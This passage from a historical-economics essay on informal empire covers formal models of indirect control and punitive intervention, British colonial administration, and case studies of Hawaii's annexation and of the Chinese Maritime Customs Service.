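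Argentina in the 1890s fits this argument, since a committee of bankers dealt with the debt and the British government stayed out. Egypt fits less well, because Britain sent an army even though Egypt's creditors also came from several countries and had tried joint control. The Suez Canal complicates the comparison because it was a fixed asset that soldiers could hold.

A correlation between plantations and colonies would not prove that investors needed colonial rule, because colonial governments also attracted planters. In much of tropical Africa, planters and traders arrived after diplomats had drawn the borders. Loans could also follow political control. American marines occupied Haiti in 1915, and its government received a large loan from New York seven years later.

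Frieden and Lake also seem to disagree about what a valuable fixed asset leads to. Frieden links it to colonial control, while Lake's later book links it to backing a local faction. Both could be right if such an asset mainly makes control worth having, and the form of control depends on how well a local ruler can protect the asset and how much it would cost to replace him.

### Hidden effort and punishment

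A foreign power often cannot tell whether its collaborator is trying to keep order. If bandits rob travelers on a trade road, the local ruler may have ignored the bandits or been unlucky. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models this problem mathematically, with a government that relies on a local ruler to prevent disturbances such as raids, riots or tax evasion.

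In each period the government either leaves the ruler alone or intervenes. If it leaves him alone, he chooses whether to make an effort, which would lower his payoff by η. The government cannot see his choice, only the size of the disturbance that follows, and large disturbances are more likely when he has made no effort. If the government intervenes, it deals with disturbances itself and decides how much extra force to use. The extra force does not reduce disturbances, and it leaves both the ruler and the government worse off. Padró i Miquel and Yared call intervention without extra force "direct control".

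They assume that expected disturbances are lowest under a ruler who makes an effort, higher under direct control and highest under a ruler who makes none. The ruler would rather make the effort than suffer an intervention. But if the two sides met only once, he would have no reason to make it, because the government could not reward or punish him later. The government would expect this and take direct control, which would leave both sides worse off than if he had made the effort.

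The government can do better in a continuing relationship. It leaves the ruler alone while disturbances are small and intervenes after a large one, so he makes the effort to avoid punishment. After the first intervention, the best arrangement alternates between periods of cooperation and punishment.

The ruler makes the effort in every cooperative period but sometimes suffers an intervention anyway, because large disturbances can happen by chance. Even when the government knows he was probably unlucky, it has to punish him, since he would stop trying if he expected to be excused. A punitive expedition is therefore not good evidence that a bargain has broken down, and several expeditions in a row may be part of a bargain that is working as well as it can.

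#### Why interventions end and come back

A government that could bind itself in advance would threaten to intervene permanently after enough large disturbances. The ruler would fear this threat most, so the government would need to carry it out less often. Without that ability, the threat is not credible, because once an intervention had begun, the government would save money by stopping the extra force and settling for ordinary direct control. It will keep paying for extra force only if it expects the ruler to cooperate again afterwards. Interventions therefore have to be temporary, which is why they recur.

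The same problem forces the government to choose between harsh interventions and long ones. The harsher the intervention, the sooner cooperation must resume for the government to be willing to go through with it. Padró i Miquel and Yared show that the best amount of extra force, i*, satisfies:

A / g′(i*) = [(πₚ − πₐ)χ + A·i*] / [g(i*) − η]

Here A is the government's cost per unit of extra force, g(i) is the harm that an intervention does to the ruler, and g′(i) is the added harm from a little more force. The expected size of disturbances is πₚ under direct control and πₐ when the ruler makes an effort, and χ is the government's cost per unit of disturbance. The left side is the government's cost of doing one more unit of harm to the ruler by using more force, and the right side is its cost of doing the same harm by staying longer. The two sides are equal because the government would otherwise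 use more of the cheaper method.

Three of the model's predictions are about what happens when these costs change:

- If preventing disturbances becomes harder for the ruler, perhaps because he has to confront popular rebels, interventions become harsher, shorter and more frequent.
- If force becomes cheaper for the government, interventions become harsher but less frequent.
- If disturbances become more damaging to the government, interventions also become harsher and less frequent.

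A government with a cheap and frightening army may rarely use it. Padró i Miquel and Yared quote the strategist Edward Luttwak on the Ottoman Empire, where "a massacre once in a while remained an effective warning for decades". Expeditions may be rare on a frontier because people there are very afraid of them.

Rome's German frontier follows the pattern quite closely. In AD 9 Arminius, a noble of the Cherusci who had Roman citizenship, led an uprising that destroyed three legions. Germanicus punished the tribes in a brutal campaign from AD 14 to 16. The emperor Tiberius then recalled him, saying that he had achieved more in Germany by policy than by force. Rome went back to holding tribes responsible for raids from their land, and sent further expeditions in AD 21, 42 and 50. It later made a nephew of Arminius king of the Cherusci. Padró i Miquel and Yared chose this case, along with Israel's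 relations with the Palestinian Authority and Russia's with Chechnya, to illustrate the model, so it does not test the model against other explanations.

#### Payments, concessions and replacement

The basic model leaves out money, but Padró i Miquel and Yared also consider a government that can pay the ruler for quiet periods. Under some conditions, the government can replace force altogether with payments that may stop after a large disturbance. Whether a relationship settles into this pattern depends partly on early luck, since a run of large disturbances can lead to repeated interventions instead. Two similar territories could therefore end up under very different kinds of control.

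In the model, the government uses force because the ruler can pay only so much. If it could fine him any amount after a large disturbance, it would always prefer a fine to an expedition, because it would gain from the fine and lose from the expedition. A poor ruler is therefore more exposed to violence than a rich one.

The government might also replace the ruler. In the model, it punishes only by replacement if replacing the ruler costs less than a certain amount, and only by intervention if replacing him costs more. The model assumes that the new ruler is identical to the old one, which was not true when Tewfik replaced Ismail in Egypt.

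Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that their model cannot explain how indirect control begins or ends, because its conditions never change and always make indirect control the best arrangement. Their discussion of concessions suggests what might happen if conditions did change. If a government could end all disturbances by granting something like independence, and preferred this to direct control, it would have less to gain from restoring cooperation. It would then be less willing to bear the burden of punishment, and would intervene more often and for shorter periods.

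The same reasoning should apply if direct control becomes cheaper. The government then has a better alternative to cooperation, so its threats of extra force are less credible and it has to intervene more often. An observer might see more expeditions and conclude that the local ruler is failing, when in fact direct control has become cheaper.

### The cost of ruling directly

A dominant power that takes over a territory still has to rely on people it cannot watch. The economist Roger Myerson (2022) describes how the British dealt with this in Africa in *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire*. A district officer supervised all political and legal matters for perhaps 50,000 people. He was supposed to spend at least two months a year touring his district, and his superiors would question him about it if there was unrest. A provincial commissioner, himself a former district officer, supervised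 three or four districts. The government also moved officers every few years, so each man's successor would hear any complaints about him.

Because officers changed posts so often, their promises were worth less. A chief who had cooperated in return for a promise of support wanted to know whether the next officer would keep it. Officers therefore had to write down their promises to local leaders and leave notes for their successors. Commissioners stayed longer in one place and were responsible for keeping policy consistent.

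Myerson also thinks that the British could promise long-term protection because nobody had set a date for them to leave. This suggests that formal rule may have a benefit to weigh against the cost of administration. In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, both sides lose because the government cannot bind itself. If annexation convinces local supporters that the government will still be there in twenty years, they may accept smaller payments or take greater risks for it. But sovereignty does not guarantee that a government will keep its word. Britain annexed the Transvaal in 1877 and gave it up four years later, which was discouraging for anyone there who had sided with the British.

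British protection could also damage chiefs' relations with their own people. According to Myerson, a chief before colonial rule needed supporters who would fight for him if a rival challenged him, but under the British peace he needed only the district officer's approval. Village councils lost powers to headmen whom the chiefs appointed, and often the only remedy against a chief was to complain to the officer. This made the officer more influential and the district easier to run for a time, but it weakened what Robinson saw as the collaborator's more important bargain, the one with his own society.

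Myerson cites an estimate that British Africa had about 12,000 colonial troops in 1930, most of them recruited locally, which he considers remarkably few. He gives much of the credit to the officers' political work. But in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, a government may also use little force because people remember what it did earlier. The 1930 troop numbers can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out the cost of the original conquest.

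Local institutions affect the cost of both kinds of rule. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), by John Gerring and others, argues that dominant powers are more likely to rule indirectly where the subordinate society is already centralised. A central authority can make a bargain and get people to keep it. This fits Nigeria, where the British governed through existing emirs in the north but had to invent chiefs in the south-east. But a centralised state may also be cheaper to rule directly after conquest, because the tax registers and courts are already there. The British took over much of the Mughal revenue system in Bengal for this reason. Gerring's argument therefore works best where local officials would stop cooperating if a foreigner removed their ruler.

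### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of a territory is worth 100 a year to a dominant power. Indirect control costs 40 a year. The power pays 20 to its collaborator, loses 15 to slippage (whatever he keeps for himself or fails to deliver), and expects to spend 5 on intervention, for example because an expedition costs 50 and is necessary one year in ten. Direct rule would cost 45 a year.

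| | Indirect control leaves | Direct rule leaves |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 − 20 − 15 − 5 = 60 | 100 − 45 = 55 |
| Expected intervention rises to 15 | 100 − 20 − 15 − 15 = 50 | 100 − 45 = 55 |
| Direct rule's cost falls to 35 | 100 − 20 − 15 − 5 = 60 | 100 − 35 = 65 |

At the start, the power should keep its collaborator even though he wastes or withholds 15 a year. If it needs an expedition three years in ten, direct rule becomes better than indirect control. But if the power could leave and gain 57 a year from trade with the independent country, withdrawal would be better still.

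Direct rule can also become the better choice without any change in the collaborator's behaviour. In the last row, he delivers as much as before, and the arrangement still leaves the power 60. The power replaces him because it can now do his work for less, perhaps thanks to a railway, a telegraph line, better medicine for its officials or a supply of trained clerks.

Gallagher and Robinson had takeover after breakdown in mind when they wrote of "trade with rule when necessary". Under Robinson's theory of collaboration, we would also look for a bargain that has failed. But a takeover can happen because direct rule has become cheap, even if the bargain has held. A loyal collaborator can then protect himself only by accepting less. In the example, he would have to accept less than 15 instead of 20 to be worth keeping. So cheaper direct rule can hurt collaborators even without a takeover, and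 a fall in what they receive may be the first sign that direct rule has become cheaper.

The British annexation of Oudh in 1856 comes close to this second kind of takeover. Oudh's rulers had lent the East India Company money and ceded it territory, and they had not turned against it. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, justified the annexation by their misgovernment, but he also looked forward to the revenue and thought direct rule would be profitable. The next year, Oudh became a centre of the great rebellion. The calculation depends on what a government expects direct rule to cost, and that expectation may be badly wrong.

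The table also leaves out the cost of takeover. Takeover gains the imperial power 5 a year in both lower rows. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent gain of that size is worth 100 today, so a conquest that costs more than 100 is not worthwhile. This could explain why governments often put up with poor collaborators for a long time.

### What the calculation leaves out

These costs leave out rival powers, although rivalry affected the timing of several British annexations. In the example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that another power will take the territory, and that only sovereignty would prevent this. The expected value of informal control falls from 100 to 90, so indirect control leaves 50 instead of 60. Direct rule, which costs 45 and leaves 55, is now the better choice, even though the collaborator is as useful as before and direct rule costs the same. The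 annexation of Lagos looks more like this case than like either kind of takeover in the table.

International law can also make formal rule less worthwhile. Since 1945 the United Nations Charter has forbidden states to take territory by force. A government that does so today risks sanctions and the loss of allies, even if the territory would be cheap to govern.

The models also treat the dominant power as one person who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits, but in practice the costs and benefits fall on different people. Suppose that under indirect control the home treasury pays 25 for transfers and interventions, while merchants lose 15 to slippage. Direct rule costs 45, of which local taxpayers pay 40 and the home treasury pays 5. Ministers who look at their own budget will prefer direct rule, and so will the merchants, although it costs 5 more in total. J. A. Hobson complained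 about this sort of difference when he wrote that a few people profited from an empire for which others paid. Myerson notes that colonial agents set up stable governments at negligible cost to taxpayers at home, which helps explain why parliaments tolerated them.

Domestic politics can also lead a cabinet to reject a profitable annexation, because voters dislike it or because a department does not want the work. The Colonial Office, for example, did not at first want Lagos. Cabinets also often got their figures from consuls and officers who wanted expansion.

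Legitimacy is harder to quantify because it depends on what the dominant power does. Padró i Miquel and Yared allow for a loss of legitimacy that makes it harder for a ruler to prevent disturbances, but they treat that loss as independent of the dominant power's actions. In Egypt, much of the loss came from foreign interventions such as the joint note of January 1882.

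## Why did planter influence in Hawaii end in annexation?

Settlers who already dominated the Hawaiian kingdom's economy and much of its politics pushed for annexation. They overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani in January 1893 and offered the country to the United States the following month. The United States turned them down at first, and Congress accepted only in 1898, when the settlers were securely in power and their sugar was selling well. Informal methods were therefore working when the United States annexed Hawaii, which is hard to explain if a dominant power annexes only after such methods have failed.

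### Land and foreign ministers

Kamehameha I had united the islands under one monarchy by 1810. Missionaries from New England arrived in 1820 and taught the chiefs Christianity and Western political economy. The kingdom adopted a constitution in 1840 and soon had a cabinet, a civil service and courts. La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii* reports that missionaries and other foreigners regularly served in the cabinet until the monarchy ended. Hancock's *On the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Monarchy, 1893* argues that Hawaiians adopted a European style of monarchy to protect their independence, but that doing so also made the islands more hospitable to foreign capital.

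The Great Māhele, or division, a land reform that began in 1844, had a similar effect. It turned overlapping rights in land into private property. The government and the chiefs each received about 1.5 million acres, the king about 900,000, and commoners, the great majority of the population, less than 40,000. An 1850 law then allowed foreigners to own land outright. The Hawaiian historian Lilikalā Kameʻeleihiwa traces the reform to a king's traditional duty to redistribute land. La Croix and James Roumasset trace it to the rising value of sugar land, which investors would irrigate only if they had secure title. Their explanation resembles Hopkins's account of Lagos, except that in Hawaii an independent government gave foreigners the property law they wanted.

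The Library of Congress' *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1894. Appendix 2* puts the foreign share of the land at 90 percent by the 1890s. This cannot be right for the islands as a whole, because in 1898 the Hawaiian government ceded about 1.8 million acres of public and former crown land to the United States, more than two-fifths of all land in the islands. The figure may be roughly right for private land.

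Many Hawaiians objected early on. In 1845 commoners petitioned the king to dismiss his foreign officials and to stop foreigners from buying land. But epidemics and low birth rates reduced the number of Hawaiians from about 71,000 in 1853 to 41,000 in 1890.

### How the sugar treaty made Hawaii dependent

Between 1850 and 1870 the American duty on sugar ranged from 20 to 42 percent, which limited how much Hawaii could profitably grow. In 1874 sugar interests helped Kalākaua win the throne against Queen Emma, who leaned towards Britain. He immediately sought a trade agreement with the United States. Under the reciprocity treaty of 1875, which took effect in 1876, Hawaiian sugar entered the United States duty-free, and most American manufactures entered Hawaii on the same terms. Kalākaua also promised not to lease any harbour to another power.

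The American government cared more about that promise than about sugar. Econlib's *Hawaii*, a chapter by the American economist Frank Taussig, attributes the treaty mainly to fear that Britain would acquire the islands. *Sugar and Paradise* (2024) traces Washington's interest in controlling Hawaii partly to American entrepreneurs there, such as Henry A. P. Carter, who lobbied for American control when their businesses were in danger.

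Taussig also explains why the treaty was so profitable. Most of the sugar Americans ate still came from countries whose exporters paid a duty of about two cents a pound, so the American price stayed high enough to cover the duty. Hawaiian planters sold at the same price without paying it, which earned them an extra $40 on each 2,000-pound ton.

The planters' exports to the United States rose from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890. The plantations employed 3,921 people in 1872 and 20,536 in 1892, and most of the new workers were contract labourers from China, Japan and Portugal.

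*The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* (La Croix and Grandy, 1997) argues that this growth weakened Hawaii's bargaining position. The treaty ran for seven years, after which either side could end it on a year's notice. By 1883 the planters had invested heavily in fields, irrigation and mills that would be profitable only if they could keep selling to Americans duty-free. The United States could manage without the treaty, since Hawaii bought a negligible share of American exports. Somerville's *A Sweet Deal* cites La Croix and Grandy's estimate that duty-free Hawaiian sugar cost the American treasury $2.5 million in 1882. The planters faced what economists call a hold-up problem, in which one partner has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, so the other can demand better terms.

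The United States asked to use Pearl Harbor as a naval station in return for renewing its treaty with Hawaii. Kalākaua refused, and the old treaty stayed in force from year to year. Washington had a strong threat in ending the treaty, but it did not yet control Hawaiian harbour policy, because the king was willing to risk losing the treaty.

### The constitution of 1887

The planters were not willing to risk it, and they had other quarrels with Kalākaua. Andrade's *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy* describes a series of political and economic crises between 1880 and 1886 that brought the kingdom close to class warfare. Lorrin Thurston, a lawyer and the grandson of missionaries, led the Hawaiian League, a group of mostly American businessmen. On 6 July 1887 a militia linked to the League threatened the king until he signed a new constitution. People soon called it the Bayonet Constitution,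 as the National Archives' *The 1897 Petition Against the Annexation of Hawaii* explains.

The 1887 constitution transferred most of the king's power to his cabinet. It set a property requirement for electing the upper house that most Hawaiians could not meet, and it excluded Asians from voting altogether. But it let American and European residents vote without becoming Hawaiian subjects, so they could keep the protection of their own governments. James Blount, who later investigated the overthrow for the American government, wrote in a report reproduced by the University of Hawaii at Manoa Library that two-thirds of the foreigners had not naturalised before 1887 because they would not give up that protection.

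Voters elected a pro-American government in September, and in October Kalākaua signed a treaty extension giving the United States access to Pearl Harbor for as long as the treaty lasted. The United States gained this access without sending troops, and it built nothing there for about twenty years.

### The McKinley Tariff

In September 1890 Congress passed the McKinley Tariff, which removed the duty on raw sugar from every country and paid American growers a bounty of two cents a pound. Hawaiian sugar still entered duty-free, but so did Cuban sugar, and Hawaiian planters did not qualify for the bounty. Taussig repeats a report that the price of sugar in the islands fell from $100 to $60 a ton in a single day. The $40 drop equaled the treaty's value to the planters. Hawaii's merchandise exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892.

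It is less clear how close the planters came to ruin. Castle (1999) writes in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894* that by the summer of 1892 the price of sugar was below the cost of production. Taussig points out that output did not shrink during these years, and thinks the planters mostly gave up their extravagances and improved their methods. If many of them had been losing money on every ton, some would probably have cut production.

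Castle shows fairly convincingly that Congress was hardly thinking about Hawaii, though some historians have suspected it of trying to undermine the kingdom. William McKinley, then a congressman, had promised western voters cheap sugar. James Blaine, the secretary of state, wanted to use access to the American sugar market to win concessions from Latin America. The two men fought over this for months.

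La Croix and Grandy describe the United States as acting "opportunistically" in 1890, which suggests that it deliberately took advantage of a weaker partner. Castle's evidence does not support that, but the planters suffered the same loss either way. Congress could ignore them because they had no votes in American elections and no way to retaliate. Lake's theory of hierarchy deals mainly with the danger that the weaker partner will behave badly, but here the stronger partner made the agreement nearly worthless without breaking its terms.

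In 1891 Blaine proposed giving Hawaiian planters the same bounty as American ones if Hawaii accepted a permanent treaty, gave up a naval station at Pearl Harbor for good, informed Washington before making treaties with anyone else, and let the United States land troops when it thought order was in danger. These terms would have made Hawaii a protectorate in all but name. Kalākaua had died that January, and his sister and successor, Liliʻuokalani, rejected every part of the proposal.

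Many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation now saw it as the only secure way to get the bounty of two cents a pound. Others still opposed it, including Claus Spreckels, the richest sugar magnate in the islands. Annexation would have applied American law, which restricted Chinese immigration and did not enforce the labour contracts that bound plantation workers for years at a time. Planters therefore had to weigh the bounty against the loss of their cheapest workers.

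### January 1893

Liliʻuokalani wanted a new constitution that would restore the powers of the crown and the political rights that Hawaiians had lost in 1887. On Saturday 14 January 1893 she was ready to proclaim it, but her ministers objected and she gave way. On Monday she announced that she would seek changes only by constitutional means.

By then her opponents had formed a Committee of Safety. Its thirteen members were mostly Honolulu lawyers and businessmen with an interest in sugar, and few were full-time planters. They wanted annexation but did not say so in public. John Stevens, the American minister to Hawaii, was their ally.

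Stevens had already compared formal and informal control in a November 1892 dispatch to his government, which President Grover Cleveland quoted in his message to Congress of December 1893. One option was a customs union, the permanent cession of Pearl Harbor and an unstated American protectorate. Stevens preferred annexation, which he thought would be "the cheapest and least embarrassing in the end". Earlier in 1892, he had asked how far he could depart from the usual rules on landing troops if a revolution took place.

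Stevens was not the first American officer to interfere in Hawaiian politics. *How Hawai'i Evaded Annexation in 1868* includes the Hawaiian government's complaint that the commander of an American warship, the *Lackawanna*, had encouraged attacks on the government and tried to make himself a power in the community.

On Monday afternoon more than 160 armed men from the USS *Boston* landed in Honolulu with artillery. Their stated purpose was to protect American lives and property, but they camped within sight of the palace and across the street from the government building, some distance from most American homes and businesses. The next day the committee entered the unguarded building and proclaimed a provisional government, to last "until terms of union with the United States of America" could be agreed. Stevens recognised it within an hour, according to Cleveland.

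The queen still had at least 500 armed men, the barracks and the police station. She could probably have defeated the committee but not the United States. She surrendered under protest to the superior force of the United States and asked its government to reinstate her once it knew the facts. President Benjamin Harrison sent an annexation treaty to the Senate on 15 February, 32 days after the committee first met. The committee's representatives had spent 15 of those days travelling to Washington.

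### The Blount and Morgan reports

Cleveland succeeded Harrison in March, withdrew the treaty and sent Blount, a former congressman from Georgia, to Honolulu. Blount concluded that the coup's leaders had agreed on annexation with Stevens beforehand and would never have attempted the coup without his promise to protect them.

The Senate held its own inquiry under John Morgan of Alabama, a Democrat who favoured annexation. In the *Report from the Committee on Foreign Relations*, published on 26 February 1894, Morgan found the landing of troops justified and blamed the crisis on the queen's attempt to replace the constitution. He criticised Stevens only for declaring an American protectorate on 1 February 1893, which Washington had disavowed. According to a contemporary report in Nebraska Newspapers, four Republicans on the committee supported Morgan and the four other Democrats dissented, giving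 him a majority of one.

Both inquiries had weaknesses. Blount's critics complained that he had neglected the leaders of the coup, and much of what he collected was unsworn. Morgan took sworn testimony, but only in Washington, and he relied heavily on American witnesses.

The best evidence does not depend on trusting either man. It is a letter that Sanford Dole, the head of the new government, wrote to Stevens on the day of the coup. Dole thanked Stevens for recognising the government and admitted that his side had not yet taken the police station. He also asked the American commander to take charge of the new government's forces, though Stevens noted that nobody did so. The letter contradicts the Harrison administration's claim that recognition came only after the new government had taken the police station and other key buildings. It supports Blount on how much the new government depended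 on American backing, though it does not prove an earlier agreement.

The evidence does not support Cleveland's claim that the committee would never have existed without Stevens. Some of its leaders had used their own militia to force a constitution on the king in 1887, so they did not need an American diplomat to suggest acting against the monarchy. In 1993 the U.S. Congress apologised to Native Hawaiians for the overthrow and acknowledged that American agents had taken part.

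### A president who refused

Cleveland would not resubmit the treaty. He argued that the United States had been in danger of setting up a government in order to acquire territory from it, and so of controlling both sides of the bargain. He offered to help restore the queen if she granted the plotters amnesty, but she did not accept at first. Dole refused to step down in any case. The reply to the American minister, which the U.S. State Department published, quotes President Andrew Jackson's 1836 statement that the United States avoided interfering in other nations' internal disputes.

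Cleveland had referred the question to Congress, which did nothing to restore the queen, and he would not use force himself. The settlers, who had needed American troops to take power, could now keep it in defiance of an American president. They proclaimed a republic in July 1894, with Dole as president and a restricted electorate. In January 1895 they put down an armed uprising and imprisoned the queen.

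Congress then rescued the republic's finances, again without giving Hawaii much thought. The Wilson-Gorman Tariff of August 1894 restored the duty on foreign sugar, which made Hawaii's exemption valuable again. But the treaty could now be ended on a year's notice, and the planters had learned that a tariff change could hurt them even while the treaty remained in force.

### The petitions of 1897

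McKinley became president in March 1897 and signed a new annexation treaty in June. That autumn Hui Aloha ʻĀina, the Hawaiian Patriotic League, organised a petition against it at public meetings on the five principal islands. The men's and women's branches collected 21,269 signatures in about three weeks. A recent census had counted about 39,000 Hawaiians and part-Hawaiians. Four delegates took the 556-page petition to Washington in December and, with Liliʻuokalani, lobbied senators against the treaty.

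The signatures equal about 55 percent of the Hawaiian population, including infants, so the share of adults who signed may well have been higher. But people who sign at a public meeting lack the privacy of a secret ballot, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that children were among the signers. Thurston wrote a report on the petition for the annexationists. Even if one signature in five were invalid, the rest would equal 44 percent of all Hawaiians, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that they welcomed annexation or did not care. The petition doesn't show what the islands' other residents wanted, and nobody asked them. Hawaii had about 109,000 people in 1896, many of them Asian labourers with no vote.

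For much of the twentieth century, historians made little use of this evidence. Noenoe Silva, a Hawaiian political scientist, argued in *Aloha Betrayed* (2004) that these historians had relied on English-language records and so mistook Hawaiians for passive spectators. Hawaiian-language newspapers contain decades of political argument and reports of the meetings where people signed. Silva also describes a second petition, to restore the monarchy, for which another organisation collected about 17,000 names. The two totals add up to nearly the whole Hawaiian population, so many people must have signed both. The University of Hawaii at Manoa Library credits Silva and Nālani Minton with bringing the anti-annexation petition back into public view. A complete copy returned to Hawaii in 1998.

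By the end of February 1898, only 46 senators were willing to vote for the treaty, and it needed about 60. The petition and the delegates' lobbying probably helped keep support low, although some senators opposed the treaty for other reasons, such as protecting sugar growers in their own states.

### War and the joint resolution

The war with Spain began in April 1898 and soon spread to the Philippines, which made a naval station halfway across the Pacific look much more useful. Supporters of annexation in Congress replaced the treaty with a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. The Senate passed it by 42 votes to 21, and McKinley signed it on 7 July. The Senate vote was exactly the two-thirds majority a treaty would have needed, so the war may have changed some opinions as well as the procedure.

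American ships could already use Honolulu, and the United States still had its rights at Pearl Harbor. Annexation made those rights permanent and excluded rivals, of which Japan was the most plausible. Japanese citizens made up a large part of the plantation workforce, and in 1897 Japan sent a warship to Honolulu in a dispute over immigration and protested against McKinley's annexation treaty.

Strategy explains the annexation of Hawaii much better than Gallagher and Robinson's formula of "trade with rule when necessary", because American trade did not need rule in 1898. Congress annexed Hawaii partly to support a war in the Philippines. *Africa and the Victorians* attributes a similar motive to British ministers, who took African territory to protect the route to India.

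### Why collaborators might want annexation

Robinson thought settlers made ideal collaborators, but in Hawaii they were a small minority. They had a good bargain with the United States but almost none with most of the people they governed. Cleveland remarked that nobody in the provisional government claimed it could win a popular vote. Collaborators in this position have a reason to seek annexation, because foreign sovereignty can protect them from their own society, so they no longer need its consent. Robinson's theory largely overlooks this motive.

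The planters also wanted annexation because of American tariff law. Frieden linked colonial rule to assets that soldiers can guard, such as Hawaii's plantations. But the danger the planters faced after 1890 was a change in the law of a country where they had no representation, and soldiers could not have protected them from that. Annexation made them domestic producers, so Congress could no longer favour American growers over them in the same way.

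In Robinson's theory, collaborators usually fail because the foreign power demands too much or because their own people turn against them. The 1890 crisis began in Congress, for reasons that had nothing to do with Hawaii. Robinson's later, excentric theory allows for this, since it places the causes of empire in the relation between both sides, but it would not have led anyone to look for those causes in an argument about western voters and Latin American markets. It also does not explain why one American president refused the islands and the next took them.

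Unlike Dosunmu of Lagos, who lost his authority when Britain annexed his kingdom, the Hawaiian settlers kept most of theirs, and Dole became the territory's first governor. But annexation made it harder for the planters to secure labour. It extended the American ban on Chinese immigration to Hawaii in 1898, which cut off one of their main sources of workers, and in 1900 Congress abolished their bound labour contracts. The planters recruited in Japan and later the Philippines instead, and by 1908 they were shipping more than a billion pounds of sugar a year to the United States.

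## Why did foreign control of China's customs not end in annexation?

The foreigners who ran China's customs had much less to gain from annexation than the sugar planters of Hawaii, who wanted it because it would protect their market and their hold on power. The customs officials worked for the Chinese government, and a colonial governor might well have brought in his own people. The Chinese Maritime Customs Service had foreign heads from the 1850s until 1950, most of them British, and for part of that time it held much of the government's money. Foreign control of the customs grew for more than half a century without leading to annexation, and Chinese governments then took back most of that control.

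### Shanghai, 1854

The Opium War of 1839–42 ended in treaties that opened five Chinese ports to foreign trade and fixed low duties there. In 1853 rebels called the Small Swords captured the Chinese city at Shanghai and drove out the officials who collected the duties. Horowitz explains in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* that foreign diplomats hoped the ruling Qing dynasty would recover the city and feared that the treaties would break down if merchants paid nothing in the meantime.

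In June 1854 the British, American and French consuls agreed with the taotai, a senior Chinese official in Shanghai, that he would appoint three foreign customs inspectors, one nominated by each consul. Brunero, in *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China*, therefore regards the taotai's part as a formality. The arrangement began as a temporary measure, but Qing officials kept it after the rising collapsed. Foreign merchants complained that no other port had such strict procedures.

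The court in Beijing soon had its own reason to value the inspectors, whose reports showed how much duty each port should have received. The inspectors assessed the duty on each foreign cargo and reported it to the Zongli Yamen, the foreign office that the Qing set up in 1861, while merchants paid the money into Chinese customs banks. Beijing had weaker control over other taxes. By the end of 1863 the system had spread to eleven ports.

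Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British consular official and the first Inspector General, tested how much authority a foreign employee could claim. In 1862 the Zongli Yamen let him buy a flotilla of steam gunboats to use against the Taiping rebels. He signed an agreement with its commander, Captain Sherard Osborn, that Osborn would take orders, even the emperor's, only through Lay. Chinese officials rejected this arrangement and dismissed Lay in November 1863, and the foreign powers did not try to keep him in office. The Chinese government could still dismiss the head of its customs service without penalty, so Britain had influence in the service but did not yet control it.

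### Robert Hart's service

Lay's deputy, Robert Hart, replaced him and kept the post until he died in 1911, although he left China for good in 1908. Hart, an Ulsterman, had also worked for the British consular service. In an 1864 circular he told his staff that the inspectorate was "a Chinese and not a Foreign Service". The commissioners, who ran the customs houses, were to advise the Chinese superintendent at their port and stay in the background. Hart moved to Beijing at the Yamen's request, whereas Lay had demanded the privilege of living there.

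Hart answered to the Yamen but had authority over everyone else in the Customs. He decided all promotions and transfers, and his brother, brother-in-law and nephew all rose quickly. He deliberately recruited outside Britain so that the service would not look British. Of the twelve commissioners in 1864, five were British, three American, three French and one German, but Anson Burlingame, the American minister, still complained of British dominance. Chinese employees greatly outnumbered foreigners (3,471 to 735 in 1895, according to Brunero), but none reached a responsible position in the managerial staff until after 1928.

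The service kept taking on new tasks, often because no other Chinese department had staff with the necessary language or technical skills. It built lighthouses, maintained harbours and published trade statistics. Customs officers accompanied Chinese missions that investigated the treatment of Chinese labourers in Cuba and Peru. In 1896 Hart took charge of a national postal service, which separated from the Customs in 1911.

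Most of these tasks gave foreigners little power over Chinese policy, and the revenue was far more important. *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service* reports that the Customs accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of central revenue. Customs revenue paid for much of the Qing "self-strengthening" programme, which included modern arsenals and ships.

### From assessing duties to holding the money

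Before 1895 the Qing government borrowed sparingly against its customs revenue, for example to pay for Zuo Zongtang's reconquest of Xinjiang. Then Japan defeated China and demanded payments of 230 million taels of silver, more than twice the central government's reported annual revenue. China borrowed the money abroad and pledged the customs revenue as security. One of these loans, from British and German banks in 1898, had a 45-year term, and the contract required China to leave the administration of the Customs unchanged throughout.

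Britain also wanted to settle who would succeed Hart. In February 1898 the Zongli Yamen promised that the Inspector General would be British for as long as British trade with China exceeded that of any other country. This restricted a sovereign government's choice of its own official, but China could abandon the commitment if another country's trade overtook Britain's. According to figures quoted by Brunero, British trade provided 31 per cent of Shanghai's customs revenue in 1918 and Japanese trade 45.5 per cent. By 1921 Britain was ahead there again, with 47 per cent to Japan's 29.

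In 1900 the Boxers, a popular movement against foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the court's support. Eight powers sent troops, and in 1901 they imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels, payable over 39 years and secured largely on customs revenue. The customs service also took over the collection of duties on Chinese shipping at the treaty ports. Foreign governments and bondholders now had a direct financial interest in how the service, a Chinese government department, did its work.

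The Chinese government could still reorganise the Customs. In 1906 it moved the service from the foreign ministry to a new Bureau of Revenue, which Horowitz considers an attempt to reduce the service's influence. Foreign diplomats protested, but the government held firm, and Hart wisely kept quiet.

The government lost control of the money five years later. Revolution broke out in October 1911, less than a month after Hart's death, and provinces with customs houses declared their independence. If each province kept its own duties, the foreign creditors might get nothing. Francis Aglen, the new Inspector General, reached an agreement with the foreign representatives, which a desperate government in Beijing supported. The Customs would remain a single organisation, collect the duties itself and hold them to repay foreign debts, leaving Beijing only the surplus. It deposited the money in foreign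 banks, and eventually all of it in the British-owned Hong Kong and Shanghai Bank.

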